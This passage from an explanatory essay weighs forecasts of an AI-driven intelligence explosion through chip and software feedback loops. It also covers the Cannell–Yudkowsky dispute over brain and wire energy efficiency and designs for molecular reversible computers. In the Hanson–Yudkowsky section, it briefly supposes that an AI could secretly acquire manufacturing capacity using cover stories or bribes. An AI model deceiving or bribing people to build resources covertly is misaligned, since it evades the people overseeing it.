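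They put the probability of this at only about 65%, a judgement that does not follow from the arithmetic. Adding software raises it to 75%. They combine loops by adding the values of r, so two loops at 0.6 would accelerate together even though neither would alone. If the software and chip loops were independent, the chance that at least one of them exceeded 1 would already be more than 80%. The lower figure of 75% makes sense because the loops could fail for the same reason. For example, both would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to be little help with research.

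The table gives their estimates for all three loops. The room for growth is measured in effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration alone | Chance with the loops above | Room, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 50% | 12–13 |
| Chip technology | Months to adopt new technology, many more to print chips | 65% | 75% | About 2 with current technology, 6 at the Landauer limit |
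| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% | About 5 using energy collected on Earth |

All of these probabilities leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower. Chip production has the highest probability because doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, and any improvement in their design pushes r above 1. Scarce minerals could lower r, although innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity.

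### How far the chip loop could go

The table's two figures for chip technology are the 200-fold CMOS ceiling of Ho and colleagues and the rounded gap to the Landauer limit. The CMOS ceiling is close enough to affect the test. A 200-fold improvement in efficiency takes 7.6 doublings, so if r were 3, the value for thinking alone, about two and a half doublings of cumulative research would reach it. Research would then have to produce a different kind of computer, or r would fall below 1. The historical figure of five doesn't show which would happen, since it comes entirely from conventional chips. It also measures FLOP per dollar, which rises when manufacturing gets cheaper even if each operation uses as much energy as before. Returns in energy efficiency could therefore be lower.

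A rough calculation shows why this view has a timescale of years. Suppose AI takes over the work when chip efficiency is growing at its long-run rate of 40% a year, so the first doubling takes about two years. With r at 3 until the ceiling, the whole 200-fold gain would take a little over five years, compared with about sixteen at a constant 40%. An AI workforce much larger than the human one would shorten the first doubling. But the formula omits delays, and its seventh doubling would take less than seven weeks, less than it now takes to print the chips.

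Forethought expects the delays to shrink as AI finds faster ways to build and equip factories. In its gradual scenario, hardware and software improve together at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 before speeding up. In its rapid scenario, software alone first improves by six or more orders of magnitude over some months. The resulting AI then shortens the hardware delays so much that chips start improving quickly too. Forethought considers it conceivable that effective compute could double every day, about 100 times the recent rate, and notes that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number within days. However, a fruit fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and Forethought accepts that general-purpose chips might take longer to copy.

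This view and the view that AI would reach nanotechnology within a week can predict similar hardware in the end. They differ mainly about the first few years, when an AI would still depend on factories that other people own and on machines that take months to install. The least certain part of the forecast is how long it would take to close the gap of four orders of magnitude between the best CMOS and the Landauer limit, because no existing industry provides a precedent.

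### Hanson's argument from manufacturing and growth

Forethought's loops describe the chip industry as a whole. In the 2008 debate, Hanson gave reasons to expect that no single project could get far ahead of the rest of the industry. His essay "Whither Manufacturing?" begins with a mistaken forecast. In the 1970s, many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers because computing was cheaper on large machines. They overlooked the cost of administering shared machines, and personal computers became the norm instead. Hanson thought that people had since overgeneralized from this case and pictured nanotechnology as a household appliance that could make anything.

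Large factories can often make goods more cheaply. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output grows with its volume, while the cost of its machinery grows roughly with its surface area. A plant with eight times the volume therefore costs about four times as much, which halves the cost per unit. Transport costs and the need for variety favour small plants, and Hanson did not claim to know how these factors would balance out. He told Yudkowsky that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it would be for an AI to secretly build what it needs. Yudkowsky replied that a socially skilled AI could invent cover stories or pay bribes.

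Yudkowsky's answer addresses secrecy but not the delays, because even an AI with a perfect cover story would have to wait for its supplier to deliver.

Hanson made a more general argument about growth in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans". He compared Yudkowsky's claim that a self-improving AI would either stall or take off to a start-up pitch that forecasts either tiny sales or billions. Even if half of the possible models forecast billions, very few million-dollar investments ever return billions. Feedback loops are also common in ordinary economies. For example, larger populations produce more inventors, and cheaper transport allows more specialised industries, including better transport. Hanson argued that these loops have rarely produced long periods of accelerating growth, partly because people make the easiest improvements first.

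Hanson still thought a sudden jump in growth was possible, though more likely across the whole world than inside one project. He saw human history as steady growth broken by three such jumps. In a later essay, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected that if past trends continued, the world economy would enter a transition lasting about a decade at some point in the next few centuries. After that, it might double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years now. He thought present growth was steady because most innovations are small relative to the economy.

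Yudkowsky answered that some hockey-stick forecasts come true, citing Microsoft and Google. He also thought many of the diminishing returns in human economies come from bad incentives, large organisations and regulation, which would not affect a single mind in the same way. His main objection was that Hanson's examples lacked the crucial loop in which research changes the researcher.

Like his runaway Moore's-law model, this argument covers only the thinking, but chip research also has to wait for physical results. Hanson's reasons therefore apply better to the chip industry than to software. Forethought itself expects that the owners of the semiconductor supply chain, in countries such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands, would have considerable influence over any intelligence explosion that needs better chips.

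### Revisions and criticism in 2026

The evidence for the software loop has become somewhat stronger since 2025. That year, Davidson and his co-authors put r for software at around 1, based partly on an estimate of 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Davidson co-wrote, uses newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. The paper concentrates on software because hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. A stronger software loop would still help hardware indirectly by supplying better researchers sooner.

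*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller mathematical treatment of the rule of adding loops together. It models a network in which research in one sector raises productivity in others, and higher output funds more research. In its simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Real growth would hit some limit first, but the result suggests that chip research could speed up long before AI does most of it.

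Two other papers from 2026 question how much the test can show. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that standard growth models assume any number of researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell's example is a robot factory that hires an enormous number of engineers. Its productivity won't double in ten minutes, because the engineers have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better simulators could let them test more ideas in parallel, which would raise the number who can usefully work at once.

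If methods for dividing up research improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual test still works. If they improve more slowly, an explosion could be slower or not happen, even where r was above 1 in the past. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. His objection seems especially relevant to chips, since engineers often need the result of one production run before they can plan the next.

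Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes a related criticism about generation time, the time for one full trip around a feedback loop. In a continuous model with r above 1, growth becomes infinite by a fixed date. When improvements arrive in separate generations, that can happen only if the generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite, as they do in the runaway Moore's-law model. If there is a shortest possible generation, growth can still be extremely fast, but it never becomes infinite, however large each improvement is. The paper also shows that values of r measured over a limited period are only partial evidence and can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

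Hardware has some of the longest generation times. For example, according to the paper, designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that ASML's most advanced machines use, will probably take decades. AI could shorten that greatly, but probably not to nothing. If each new generation of computing hardware took at least a year and made chips ten times more efficient, a very generous assumption by present standards, reaching the Landauer limit would take six or seven years.

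Even if progress did not keep accelerating, a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human progress into each year, according to Forethought's 2026 paper. At that rate, CMOS would reach its ceiling in about nineteen months, rather than the sixteen years implied by the long-run trend, if factories could adopt each new design as fast as AI produced it.

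## The view that little efficiency is left to gain

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who writes about AI and neuroscience, expects much less from better hardware than Yudkowsky or Forethought do. In a 2022 essay, he argued that evolution has already brought the human brain close to the practical limit of efficiency for conventional computers, and that silicon chips are approaching the same limit. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he concluded that a superintelligence would find little efficiency left to gain. His follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), defines the forecast he rejects, in which an AI goes from the ability of one person to that of a civilization within days.

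Cannell's claim covers only irreversible computers, which erase bits as they work and include both brains and present chips. He places the brain near the Pareto frontier for a 10-watt computer, where a designer could improve one property, such as energy use, only by worsening another, such as size or speed.

### The brain as a benchmark

Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows at its temperature. If so, an AI as efficient as the brain could still double its efficiency about 19 times. If Cannell is right that the brain is already close to the limit, the AI could do so only a few times.

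Cannell also cites the history of chips. He argued that if the brain were a million times less efficient than the limit, chips should have overtaken it long before they stopped improving, yet miniaturization is ending with the brain still ahead. This is weak evidence, since chip efficiency has slowed largely because ordinary transistors need several hundred millivolts to switch reliably, and a different kind of device might need less.

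The size of the brain's lead also depends on what is counted. Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals another, perform 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second. At 10 watts, that is 10^-14 to 10^-13 joules per operation. A Rubin GPU running at its peak 8-bit speed uses 2.6 × 10^-13 joules for a multiplication and an addition, only 3 to 26 times as much.

The difference is much larger when the chip has to fetch each number from memory. Cannell estimated that fetching an 8-bit weight takes about 10^-11 joules, so 10^14 fetches a second would use a kilowatt, a hundred times the brain's power. Recent high-bandwidth memory would use nearly three kilowatts. The brain avoids these fetches by storing each weight in the synapse that uses it.

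### What one synapse has to do

To show that the brain wastes little energy, Cannell has to estimate the least a synapse could use. He treats the synapse as an analog multiplier. When a signal arrives, the synapse multiplies it by a stored weight and passes the result to the receiving neuron, which adds up its inputs. Sometimes the synapse also adjusts the weight, which is how the brain learns.

An analog device represents a number by a quantity of something, here the number of charged particles that cross a membrane. If N particles cross on average, random variation changes the count by about √N. Telling apart the 2^b levels of a b-bit number therefore takes roughly

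N ≈ 2^(2b) particles.

For 8 bits, that is 65,536, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. He allows 0.1 electronvolts per particle (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). Each multiplication then takes 1.6 × 10^-15 joules, more than half a million times the Landauer limit for one bit, and the brain's synapses would need at least 0.16 to 1.6 watts in total.

The result depends heavily on how precise synapses are assumed to be. Cannell chose 8 bits because artificial neural networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn, but direct estimates for real synapses average around 5 bits, which would need only about 1,000 particles. He answers that synapses vary, and that the most precise ones account for most of the total energy use because energy use grows exponentially with precision.

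Cannell's figure agrees well with a separate estimate for silicon. Ho and colleagues calculated a ceiling on CMOS efficiency that corresponds to 1.7 × 10^-15 joules for an 8-bit multiplication and addition. Some of that agreement is luck, given how uncertain their estimate is, but it supports his view that conventional analog and digital hardware face limits of similar size.

### The tile model of wires

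The second part of the brain's energy budget is wiring. Cannell defended his account of it in a public discussion that *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) began. He divides a wire into tiles about as long as an electron's quantum wavelength, roughly 1.2 nanometres at one volt. He treats each tile as a computer that holds one bit. To pass a signal along, a tile overwrites its bit with its neighbour's, which erases information.

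Every tile must therefore dissipate energy through erasure. The Landauer minimum would be too unreliable, so Cannell assumes about one electronvolt per tile, or about 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, which is 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. He thought a lower voltage and elaborate error correction could reduce this to a tenth.

Cannell defended the model by imagining a wire cut in half. The first half has to deliver a reliable bit to the second, so each half must use the full energy needed for a reliable bit. The same reasoning applies to quarters, eighths and so on, down to the scale of an electron. A tile could in principle pass its bit on without erasing anything, but he argued that thermal noise would then build up from tile to tile until it destroyed the signal.

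The model closely matches present chips. A wire with the usual capacitance of 2 picofarads per centimetre, charged to one volt, also dissipates 100 femtojoules per millimetre (½CV²). Cannell took this agreement as strong evidence that he had found the underlying limit.

Applied to the brain, the model gives about one watt. Cannell assumes 10^9 metres of nerve fibre, or 10^18 nanometres, carrying an average of 10 bits a second:

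10^18 nm × 10 bits/s × 10^-19 J per bit per nm = 1 W

Adding the synapses brings the minimum to between 1.2 and 2.6 watts. By this estimate, a brain that runs on 10 watts uses only four to nine times the minimum.

### Heat and speed

Cannell also argued that heat keeps the brain from being much smaller. Shrinking it to a tenth of its width would shorten the wires, so they would use less energy. But each synapse would need as much energy as before, and the brain would have only a hundredth of the surface area. He calculated that without cooling, the shrunken brain would reach about 1,200 kelvins.

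John Wentworth, another participant in the discussion, objected that this calculation uses the formula for an object that cools only by radiating heat, whereas blood cools the brain and liquid or air cools chips. Cannell replied that he had meant the figure only as a starting point and that the section was not central to his case. Cannell is right that a smaller brain would be harder to cool, but engineers can already cool far more concentrated sources of heat. NVIDIA's H100 gives off 700 watts from about eight square centimetres, more than 800 times the power per unit area that Cannell gives for the brain.

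Cannell also thinks energy explains why the brain is slow. The same circuits running a thousand times faster would need 10 kilowatts, and a million times faster, 10 megawatts. Such power demands are a severe constraint for an animal, but 10 megawatts is only a tenth of the power of a 100-megawatt datacenter. Cannell accepts that digital minds could think much faster than people by using more energy, but argues that there is a limit to how little energy they could use to do it.

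### Are all those ions necessary?

Yudkowsky replied in Gietelink Oldenziel's thread with what he called a sanity check. To transmit one signal, a synapse releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, and thousands of ions flow in through the membrane. The cell then has to pump the molecules back in and the ions back out. Each of these steps is irreversible, so he could not see how the process could be within a factor of a thousand of the thermodynamic limit.

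Cannell answered that a synapse does much more than send one bit, and that its precision depends on using many particles. Yudkowsky replied that nothing in the answer explained why a 10,000-fold redundancy was necessary. Another commenter asked whether the exact amount of neurotransmitter carried meaning.

By the counting rule, a count of 10,000 molecules varies randomly by about 100, so the synapse could distinguish around 100 levels, or between 6 and 7 bits. That many molecules is reasonable if a synapse needs that precision and has to represent numbers by counting molecules. But a digital device can store the same number in seven bits, so the synapse needs so many molecules largely because its method is analog.

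The anonymous writer DaemonicSigil argued in a post that the brain is not close to thermodynamic limits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally and discarding both inputs erases 16 bits, which takes about 0.3 electronvolts, while Cannell's analog synapse needs about 10,000 electronvolts. Cannell replied that a realistic digital synapse, including the circuits that store and update its weight, would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors. Each switch, he said, would use about 10 electronvolts once wiring is included. On those figures, the digital version would use about as much energy as the brain.

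| What counts as the least energy for one synaptic operation | Joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 1 |
| 8-bit digital multiplication that erases 16 bits | 5 × 10^-20 | about 16 |
| Cannell's 8-bit analog multiplication | 1.6 × 10^-15 | 550,000 |
| 8-bit multiplication and addition at the CMOS ceiling of Ho and colleagues | 1.7 × 10^-15 | 590,000 |
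| Cannell's digital synapse, with storage, learning and wires | 1.6 × 10^-14 to 1.6 × 10^-13 | 5.5 million to 55 million |
| *For comparison: the brain at 10 watts* | 10^-14 to 10^-13 | 3.5 million to 35 million |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of row. Yudkowsky compares the brain's energy use with the minimum that physics allows, while Cannell compares it with the minimum that a familiar kind of device would need. The 16-bit figure assumes a multiplier whose intermediate steps waste no energy, and no practical irreversible design comes close to that efficiency. Cannell's largest figures assume that a synapse needs all the storage and learning circuits he gives it.

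None of these rows shows how many synaptic operations thinking requires. One commenter compared the brain to a container of gas. Simulating the gas might take 10^15 operations a second, but that doesn't mean the gas performs that many useful calculations. Cannell called this a question about software and pointed to the success of artificial neural networks as evidence that synapses do similar work. This evidence makes his comparison plausible, but it doesn't show that a better design would need as many operations.

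### Does distance have a minimum cost?

DaemonicSigil also argued that thermodynamics doesn't require energy for every nanometre that information moves, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. A device also doesn't have to use one electronvolt for each reliable bit, because it can recover most of the energy that holds the bit before erasing it. DaemonicSigil later calculated that reliable erasure could use as little as about kT.

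Cannell responded that conventional chips do throw that energy away, and that he had always been writing about conventional chips. He conceded that he should have used the word "conventional" more consistently. The qualification matters a lot, because a limit on present methods is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could invent.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, challenged the tile model even for ordinary wires. Erasure takes energy because it reduces the number of possible states. When a chip raises the voltage at one end of a short wire, the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. Neighbouring tiles never hold different bits, so no tile has an old bit to erase. Byrnes compared the model to treating every atom in a memory capacitor as a separate bit and counting the energy of billions of erasures each time the capacitor switches.

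Byrnes applied the standard ½CV² formula to a thin wire inside a grounded metal tube, with a vacuum between them. Raising the wire to 10 millivolts takes 0.0012 femtojoules per millimetre, more than 60,000 times less than the 81 femtojoules Cannell was then using. A full swing from −10 to +10 millivolts would dissipate four times as much, still more than 10,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Thermal noise on such a wire is about 0.015 millivolts at a bandwidth of one gigahertz, so the receiver could easily read the signal.

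Byrnes also argued that Cannell's tile model gives such good figures for real chips because it reproduces the extra energy that wires use when they run at a transistor's voltage. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, whereas a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.3 millivolts. Chip designers use the transistor's voltage for both because it is much simpler, so the wires use around three million times more energy than they need to.

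Closing that gap would be difficult. Byrnes described several ideas from a 2013 conference at the University of California, Berkeley, including a tiny voltage converter beside every transistor and mechanical switches that work at low voltage. He thought they were sound in principle and could cut wire losses by at least a factor of 10 to 100, but none was ready for commercial chips.

### A check with network cables

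A commenter named Kwa tested the model against ordinary equipment. Ethernet cable can carry 10 gigabits a second over 100 metres, or 10^11 nanometres, with 2 to 5 watts of power at each end. Taking the higher figure for each direction of traffic:

5 W ÷ (10^10 bits/s × 10^11 nm) = 5 × 10^-21 J per bit per nm

This is a twentieth of Cannell's main figure and half of the figure he gave for wires with error correction. It also includes the electronics at both ends, so the cable itself must use less.

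Cannell replied that Ethernet gets this low only because whole chips at each end correct its errors, which would be impossible for every tiny wire inside a processor. He also accepted that a larger wire can use less energy than the nanoscale figure, because a signal can travel further in it before more energy is needed. But he thought the savings grew too slowly with thickness to justify the extra volume. He predicted that no irreversible electronic wire at room temperature would get below 2 × 10^-21 joules per bit per nanometre.

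A participant called spxtr then calculated the losses in 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable. About nine-tenths of a one-watt input turns into heat. The cable can carry up to 160 gigabits a second, according to the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, so the loss is about 6 × 10^-23 joules per bit per nanometre, some 35 times below Cannell's proposed minimum. Lowering the input to one milliwatt cuts the heat per bit by a factor of nearly 700, because the calculated capacity only falls to about 110 gigabits a second.

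The calculation assumes ideal coding, which real equipment only approaches, but it is still strong evidence against a universal energy requirement per nanometre. Cannell could accommodate thick cables by making the tiles longer, but his model would then no longer predict a fixed limit. His better objection is the practical one that a processor needs billions of very short connections, and coaxial cables cannot replace them.

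Light, like superconductors, is hard to use in practice. Cannell agreed that optical links can carry signals without using more energy for each nanometre, but light's wavelength is around a thousand times longer than an electron's, so optical components are too bulky for most connections on a chip. Byrnes cited research at Berkeley that aims for one femtojoule per bit for a complete optical link. If wires use 100 femtojoules per millimetre, as Cannell estimated, such a link would save energy over distances greater than 10 micrometres. Cannell guessed that replacing every wire longer than 100 micrometres would affect about half of a chip's wiring and perhaps halve its energy use.

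Superconducting wires have no resistance, and some materials superconduct at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. DaemonicSigil saw no reason to dismiss such wires if a computer's builders were willing to cool it. Cannell considered them impractical for the foreseeable future. That prediction about technology may hold for human engineers, but it can't simply be assumed to hold for a superintelligence.

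### How the prize contest ended

Gietelink Oldenziel was impressed by Cannell's essay but could not tell whether its physics was right, so he offered a prize for checking it. He said in advance that he would reward entries that engaged seriously with the technical claims and advanced the debate, and that he would not decide who was correct. At the time, he found DaemonicSigil's first post unconvincing because it seemed to fall back on exotic reversible machines, which Cannell had excluded.

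The results appeared three months later in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and Ege Erdil won $150 each, and Cannell himself paid some of the prize money. Erdil, who wrote the CMOS estimate with Ho, had suggested testing the model on a cable, although he doubted at first that a cable would break Cannell's limit.

Gietelink Oldenziel had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, but the discussion made him much more sceptical of them. He said the tile model "seems likely invalid" and needed to be stated more explicitly and peer reviewed. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible and important. The awards are little evidence either way, because he called himself a layman and had promised not to rule on the physics. The circuit calculations are much better evidence, and they support Byrnes.

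### What remains of the argument

Cannell identified a serious engineering constraint in the energy that wires use. At today's voltage of about 0.7 volts, a wire of ordinary capacitance uses roughly 50 femtojoules per millimetre each time it changes state. Smaller transistors reduce this energy use only if they also shorten the wires or allow a lower voltage. To get far more computation from the same power, a designer has to solve this problem, whatever the switches are made of.

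Cannell's limit doesn't apply to fully reversible computers, the machines that advocates of a hardware leap have in mind. In the summary of his claims that Gietelink Oldenziel published, Cannell accepts that these computers are possible in theory. He expects them to be large, slow and very sensitive to noise, so they may never be useful.

An experiment could settle the dispute over wires. Engineers would build wires of several lengths on one chip, from about 10 micrometres to a millimetre, and send signals through them at 10 millivolts and room temperature. They would measure the total energy used per bit, including the energy used by the circuits that send, amplify and correct the signal. Comparing the lengths would separate the fixed energy used at the ends of a wire from the energy that increases with distance. At today's capacitance, circuit theory predicts that the second part would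 be about 0.01 femtojoules per millimetre, while Cannell's lowest limit is 2 femtojoules per millimetre. If the measured value were near 0.01 and the fixed energy were also small, chips would have far more room for improvement than he believes.

Counting synaptic operations cannot show how many of them are necessary, so measuring the brain's efficiency at thinking would require comparing the total energy that people and machines use to complete the same difficult tasks. If a conventional computer matched a person across a wide range of such tasks on one watt, that would show that the brain uses at least ten times the minimum energy needed.

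## Designs for molecular mechanical computers and their predicted efficiency

The best-known molecular designs for reversible computers, which Cannell left out of his argument, are mechanical. They use solid parts, some only a nanometre wide, that push, pull and block one another. Nobody can make these parts yet, and people disagree about whether anyone ever will. But engineers have described a few designs in enough detail to check whether they would be as efficient as their supporters expect.

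### How rod logic works

Drexler set out the most famous design, rod logic, in *Nanosystems*. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas 1999) describes the design's basic element as two knobbed rods, each about a nanometre wide, that slide in a housing and cross at right angles. The first rod's position determines whether its knob blocks the second rod or lets it pass.

Suppose an input rod blocks the crossing when set to 0 and clears it when set to 1. An output rod that crosses two such inputs can slide only when both are 1. If sliding counts as a 0, this is a NAND gate, and a designer can build every other logical function out of NAND gates.

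A mechanical clock sets the input rods first, then pulls on the output rod through a spring. The output rod slides if it is free. If it is blocked, the spring stretches instead and returns most of its energy when the clock releases it. To reset the gate, the clock withdraws the output rod and then the input rods.

Drexler's headline figures are a switching time of about 0.1 nanoseconds, less than 10^-21 joules per gate operation, and 10^16 instructions per second per watt. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki 2024) examines each one. The detailed estimates of a gate's energy use are lower than the headline figure. Rintamaki cites 5 × 10^-23 joules from Drexler's chapter on computers, and Freitas gives 1.3 × 10^-23 joules.

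### Where the machine still has to erase

Even 10^-21 joules is only about a third of the Landauer limit for erasing a bit, so a gate that erased a bit in every operation would have to dissipate more than that. Rod logic can, in principle, dissipate less than the limit because the input rods stay in place while the output rod moves, and their positions preserve the information needed to undo the step. Freitas describes a larger circuit of this kind, a "retractile cascade", which computes its answer and then runs backwards step by step to its original inputs.

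The machine has to store the answer before it runs backwards, and it has to erase that storage to reuse it. In Drexler's register, a ball sits on one side of a barrier for 0 and on the other for 1. To clear the register, the clock lowers the barrier so that the ball can move freely between the two sides. A spring-loaded rod then pushes the ball to the 0 side, which turns about kT ln 2 of work into heat. Writing a 1 takes another push, but the machine can recover the energy from that push.

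Drexler's sample computer has a million gates and 10,000 registers in a cube 400 nanometres wide, and it performs 10^9 operations a second on 60 nanowatts. If each operation takes one clock cycle, a cycle uses 6 × 10^-17 joules. The gates use 1.3 × 10^-17 joules of that. Clearing every register once per cycle would take at least another 2.9 × 10^-17 joules, about half the total.

Those specifications also explain the claimed efficiency of 10^16 instructions per joule, since 10^9 instructions a second on 60 nanowatts is 1.7 × 10^16 per joule. Rintamaki could not find an explicit calculation behind the claim and called it "plausible, but very vague".

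The predicted efficiency would be much lower without reversible logic. The sample computer erases about one bit per hundred gate operations, whereas Freitas estimates that a conventional architecture erases 10 to 100 bits per hundred. At that rate, erasure alone would cut the efficiency to between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 instructions per joule. A thoroughly retractile machine might erase less than one bit per 10,000 gate operations, which would leave friction as the main loss. According to Freitas, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle has suggested that nearly reversible operation with a slower clock could cut energy use by at least another factor of 100.

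### Replacing sliding rods with joints

Rods that slide in a housing rub against it. In *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018), Merkle, Freitas and colleagues propose a computer that largely avoids sliding. It consists of stiff links and joints that let the links turn relative to one another.

The design's main mechanism, the lock, contains two parallelogram frames joined by a connecting link. Each frame can lean to one side, like a cardboard box with its ends cut off. At rest, the link is parallel to the sides of both frames, so either frame can lean. When one leans, the link tilts and is no longer parallel to the other frame's sides, so the other frame jams. If a leaning frame represents 1 and a frame at rest represents 0, the lock can hold (0,0), (1,0) or (0,1), but not (1,1).

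The other mechanism is a balance, a bar with a joint in the middle and one at each end. The clock pushes the middle joint. If a lock holds one end still, the other end has to move, so the state of the locks determines which end moves. Each bit has two links, one that moves for a 0 and one that moves for a 1. Merkle and colleagues show how to combine locks and balances into NAND gates, memory and a complete general-purpose computer, with every part permanently connected.

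A clock with four overlapping phases moves data from one stage to the next. Running the clock backwards returns the data to where they came from, so the design also allows reversible gates.

### The simulated joint

In the molecular version, the links would be carbon nanotubes or similar structures, and each joint would turn on single chemical bonds. The friction estimate comes from *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* (Hogg, Moses and Allis, 2017). They simulated a 10,345-atom molecule in which a small diamond rotor hangs inside a diamond frame, with one bonded axle at each end.

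The rotor hardly slowed down during the five-nanosecond simulation, so its friction was inferred from random fluctuations in its spin. The same atomic jostling causes both the fluctuations and the drag. As a check, the method was also applied to one carbon nanotube turning inside another, where the rotor slows quickly enough to measure the drag directly, and the two results agreed. The bonded joint had about 120 times less friction than the nanotubes.

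For a joint that turns through an angle φ in time t, the energy lost to friction is

E = kφ²/t, with k ≈ 2.4 × 10^-35 kg m²/s.

A joint that turns one radian in 10 nanoseconds, which corresponds to a 100-megahertz clock, loses 2.4 × 10^-27 joules. Merkle and colleagues multiply this by about ten to account for the several joints in a lock, which gives 2.4 × 10^-26 joules, or about 1/120,000 of the Landauer limit. The loss is inversely proportional to the time the turn takes, so a machine that runs at half the speed loses half as much energy per operation, but it needs twice as many locks to do the same work in the same time.

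### Losses outside the joints

That estimate includes only friction in the joints, and other losses are probably much larger. Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022), in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*, point out that mechanical logic must constantly start and stop its parts. The machine loses far more than kT each time unless it recovers the kinetic energy.

Merkle and colleagues give enough detail to estimate this loss. They assume, conservatively, that half of a lock's mass, or 9 × 10^-22 kilograms, moves and reaches 6.3 metres per second at 100 megahertz. Its kinetic energy is then 1.8 × 10^-20 joules, six times the Landauer limit. The clock has to absorb and return that energy in every cycle.

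The quality factor, Q, of a vibrating part measures how well it keeps its energy. A part with energy E loses 2πE/Q per cycle. Seet and colleagues cite Q values of 1,000 to 10,000 for the tiny cantilevers of atomic force microscopes, in very high vacuum at 10 to 100 megahertz. With those values, a lock would lose 1.1 × 10^-23 to 1.1 × 10^-22 joules per cycle, roughly 500 to 5,000 times the energy lost to joint friction.

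This loss is still 26 to 260 times below the Landauer limit, so the main claim holds at 100 megahertz. At a gigahertz, the kinetic energy would be a hundred times greater, and the loss would be 0.4 to 4 times the Landauer limit even if Q stayed the same. Seet and colleagues expect Q to fall at higher frequencies and to be lower in real logic parts than in purpose-built cantilevers.

The joints also store energy, because the rotor climbs energy barriers of 8.3 × 10^-22 joules as it turns and gets the energy back on the way down. If ten joints climbed together and the machine lost 1% of the energy, the loss would be about 8 × 10^-23 joules, more than 3,000 times the loss to friction. Merkle and colleagues suggest offsetting the joints at the two ends of each link by 60 degrees, so that one descends as the other climbs.

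A realistic prediction for this lock at 100 megahertz is therefore closer to 10^-22 joules than to 10^-26. The evidence behind the various figures is also of very different kinds:

| Prediction | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Friction in one joint, 100 MHz | 2.4 × 10^-27 J | Atom-by-atom simulation of an isolated joint |
| Friction in one lock, 100 MHz | 2.4 × 10^-26 J | The joint result, multiplied by about ten |
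| Kinetic energy lost by one lock, 100 MHz | 10^-23 to 10^-22 J | Analogy with microscope cantilevers |
| One rod logic gate, about 1 GHz | 1.3 × 10^-23 J | Drexler's design calculations |
| Whole rod logic computer | about 10^16 instructions per joule | Sum of estimates for its parts |

### Independent checks

Rintamaki found that the mathematics in *Nanosystems* works well enough to be interesting, even if the machines turn out slower or weaker than Drexler suggested. His review covers the first five chapters in detail but lists the chapters on energy dissipation and mechanical computers as still to come, so it is a limited check on the computing claims. He writes that later research found kinds of friction Drexler had not included, but he doesn't estimate their effect.

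Rintamaki suspects rod logic's main advantage would be its small size. He models a modern logic gate as a cube 24 nanometres wide and describes Drexler's gate as one or two orders of magnitude smaller. By volume, his figures give a factor of about 1,400, which is a larger advantage than he describes.

Seet and colleagues tested a design of their own more directly, using a simulation that treated clusters of atoms as rigid beads and included thermal noise and drag from air. They avoided the kinetic-energy problem by making the moving parts so light that, even at 2.87 gigahertz, a gate's motion added at most 0.3 kT to its normal thermal energy. As they slowed the clock, the work needed to erase a bit approached kT ln 2, and the work needed for reversible gates fell roughly in proportion to clock speed.

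These results support the idea that molecular parts can compute with very little loss despite constant thermal motion. They don't confirm Drexler's figures, because the beads don't represent any particular molecule and the gates share no parts with his rod-based design.

### Thermal noise and errors

Heat constantly shakes a molecular machine. Merkle and colleagues calculate a sideways stiffness of 13 newtons per metre for one of their joints. At room temperature, such a joint would typically shift by about 0.02 nanometres, far less than the 10 nanometres they allow for a lock to move.

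Errors become much more common when gates are connected. In simulations by Seet and colleagues, a single gate made no errors in 120,000 runs at up to four times room temperature (1,192 kelvins). But when gates were connected directly, the last gate gave the wrong output in 4.6% of runs with two gates and 12.9% of runs with three. A chain of gates is less stiff than a single gate, and the signal didn't always reach the far end in time.

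They solved this by operating the gates one after another and adding boosters, which push each output firmly into position. Four gates in a row then made no errors in 60,000 runs at up to three times room temperature. This requires more control, since a chain of *n* gates needs *n* + 1 separate drives. They also built a half-adder, a circuit that adds two bits, and reduced its errors by adding more boosters. Each of the two rounds of improvements increased the signal's travel time by about a fifth.

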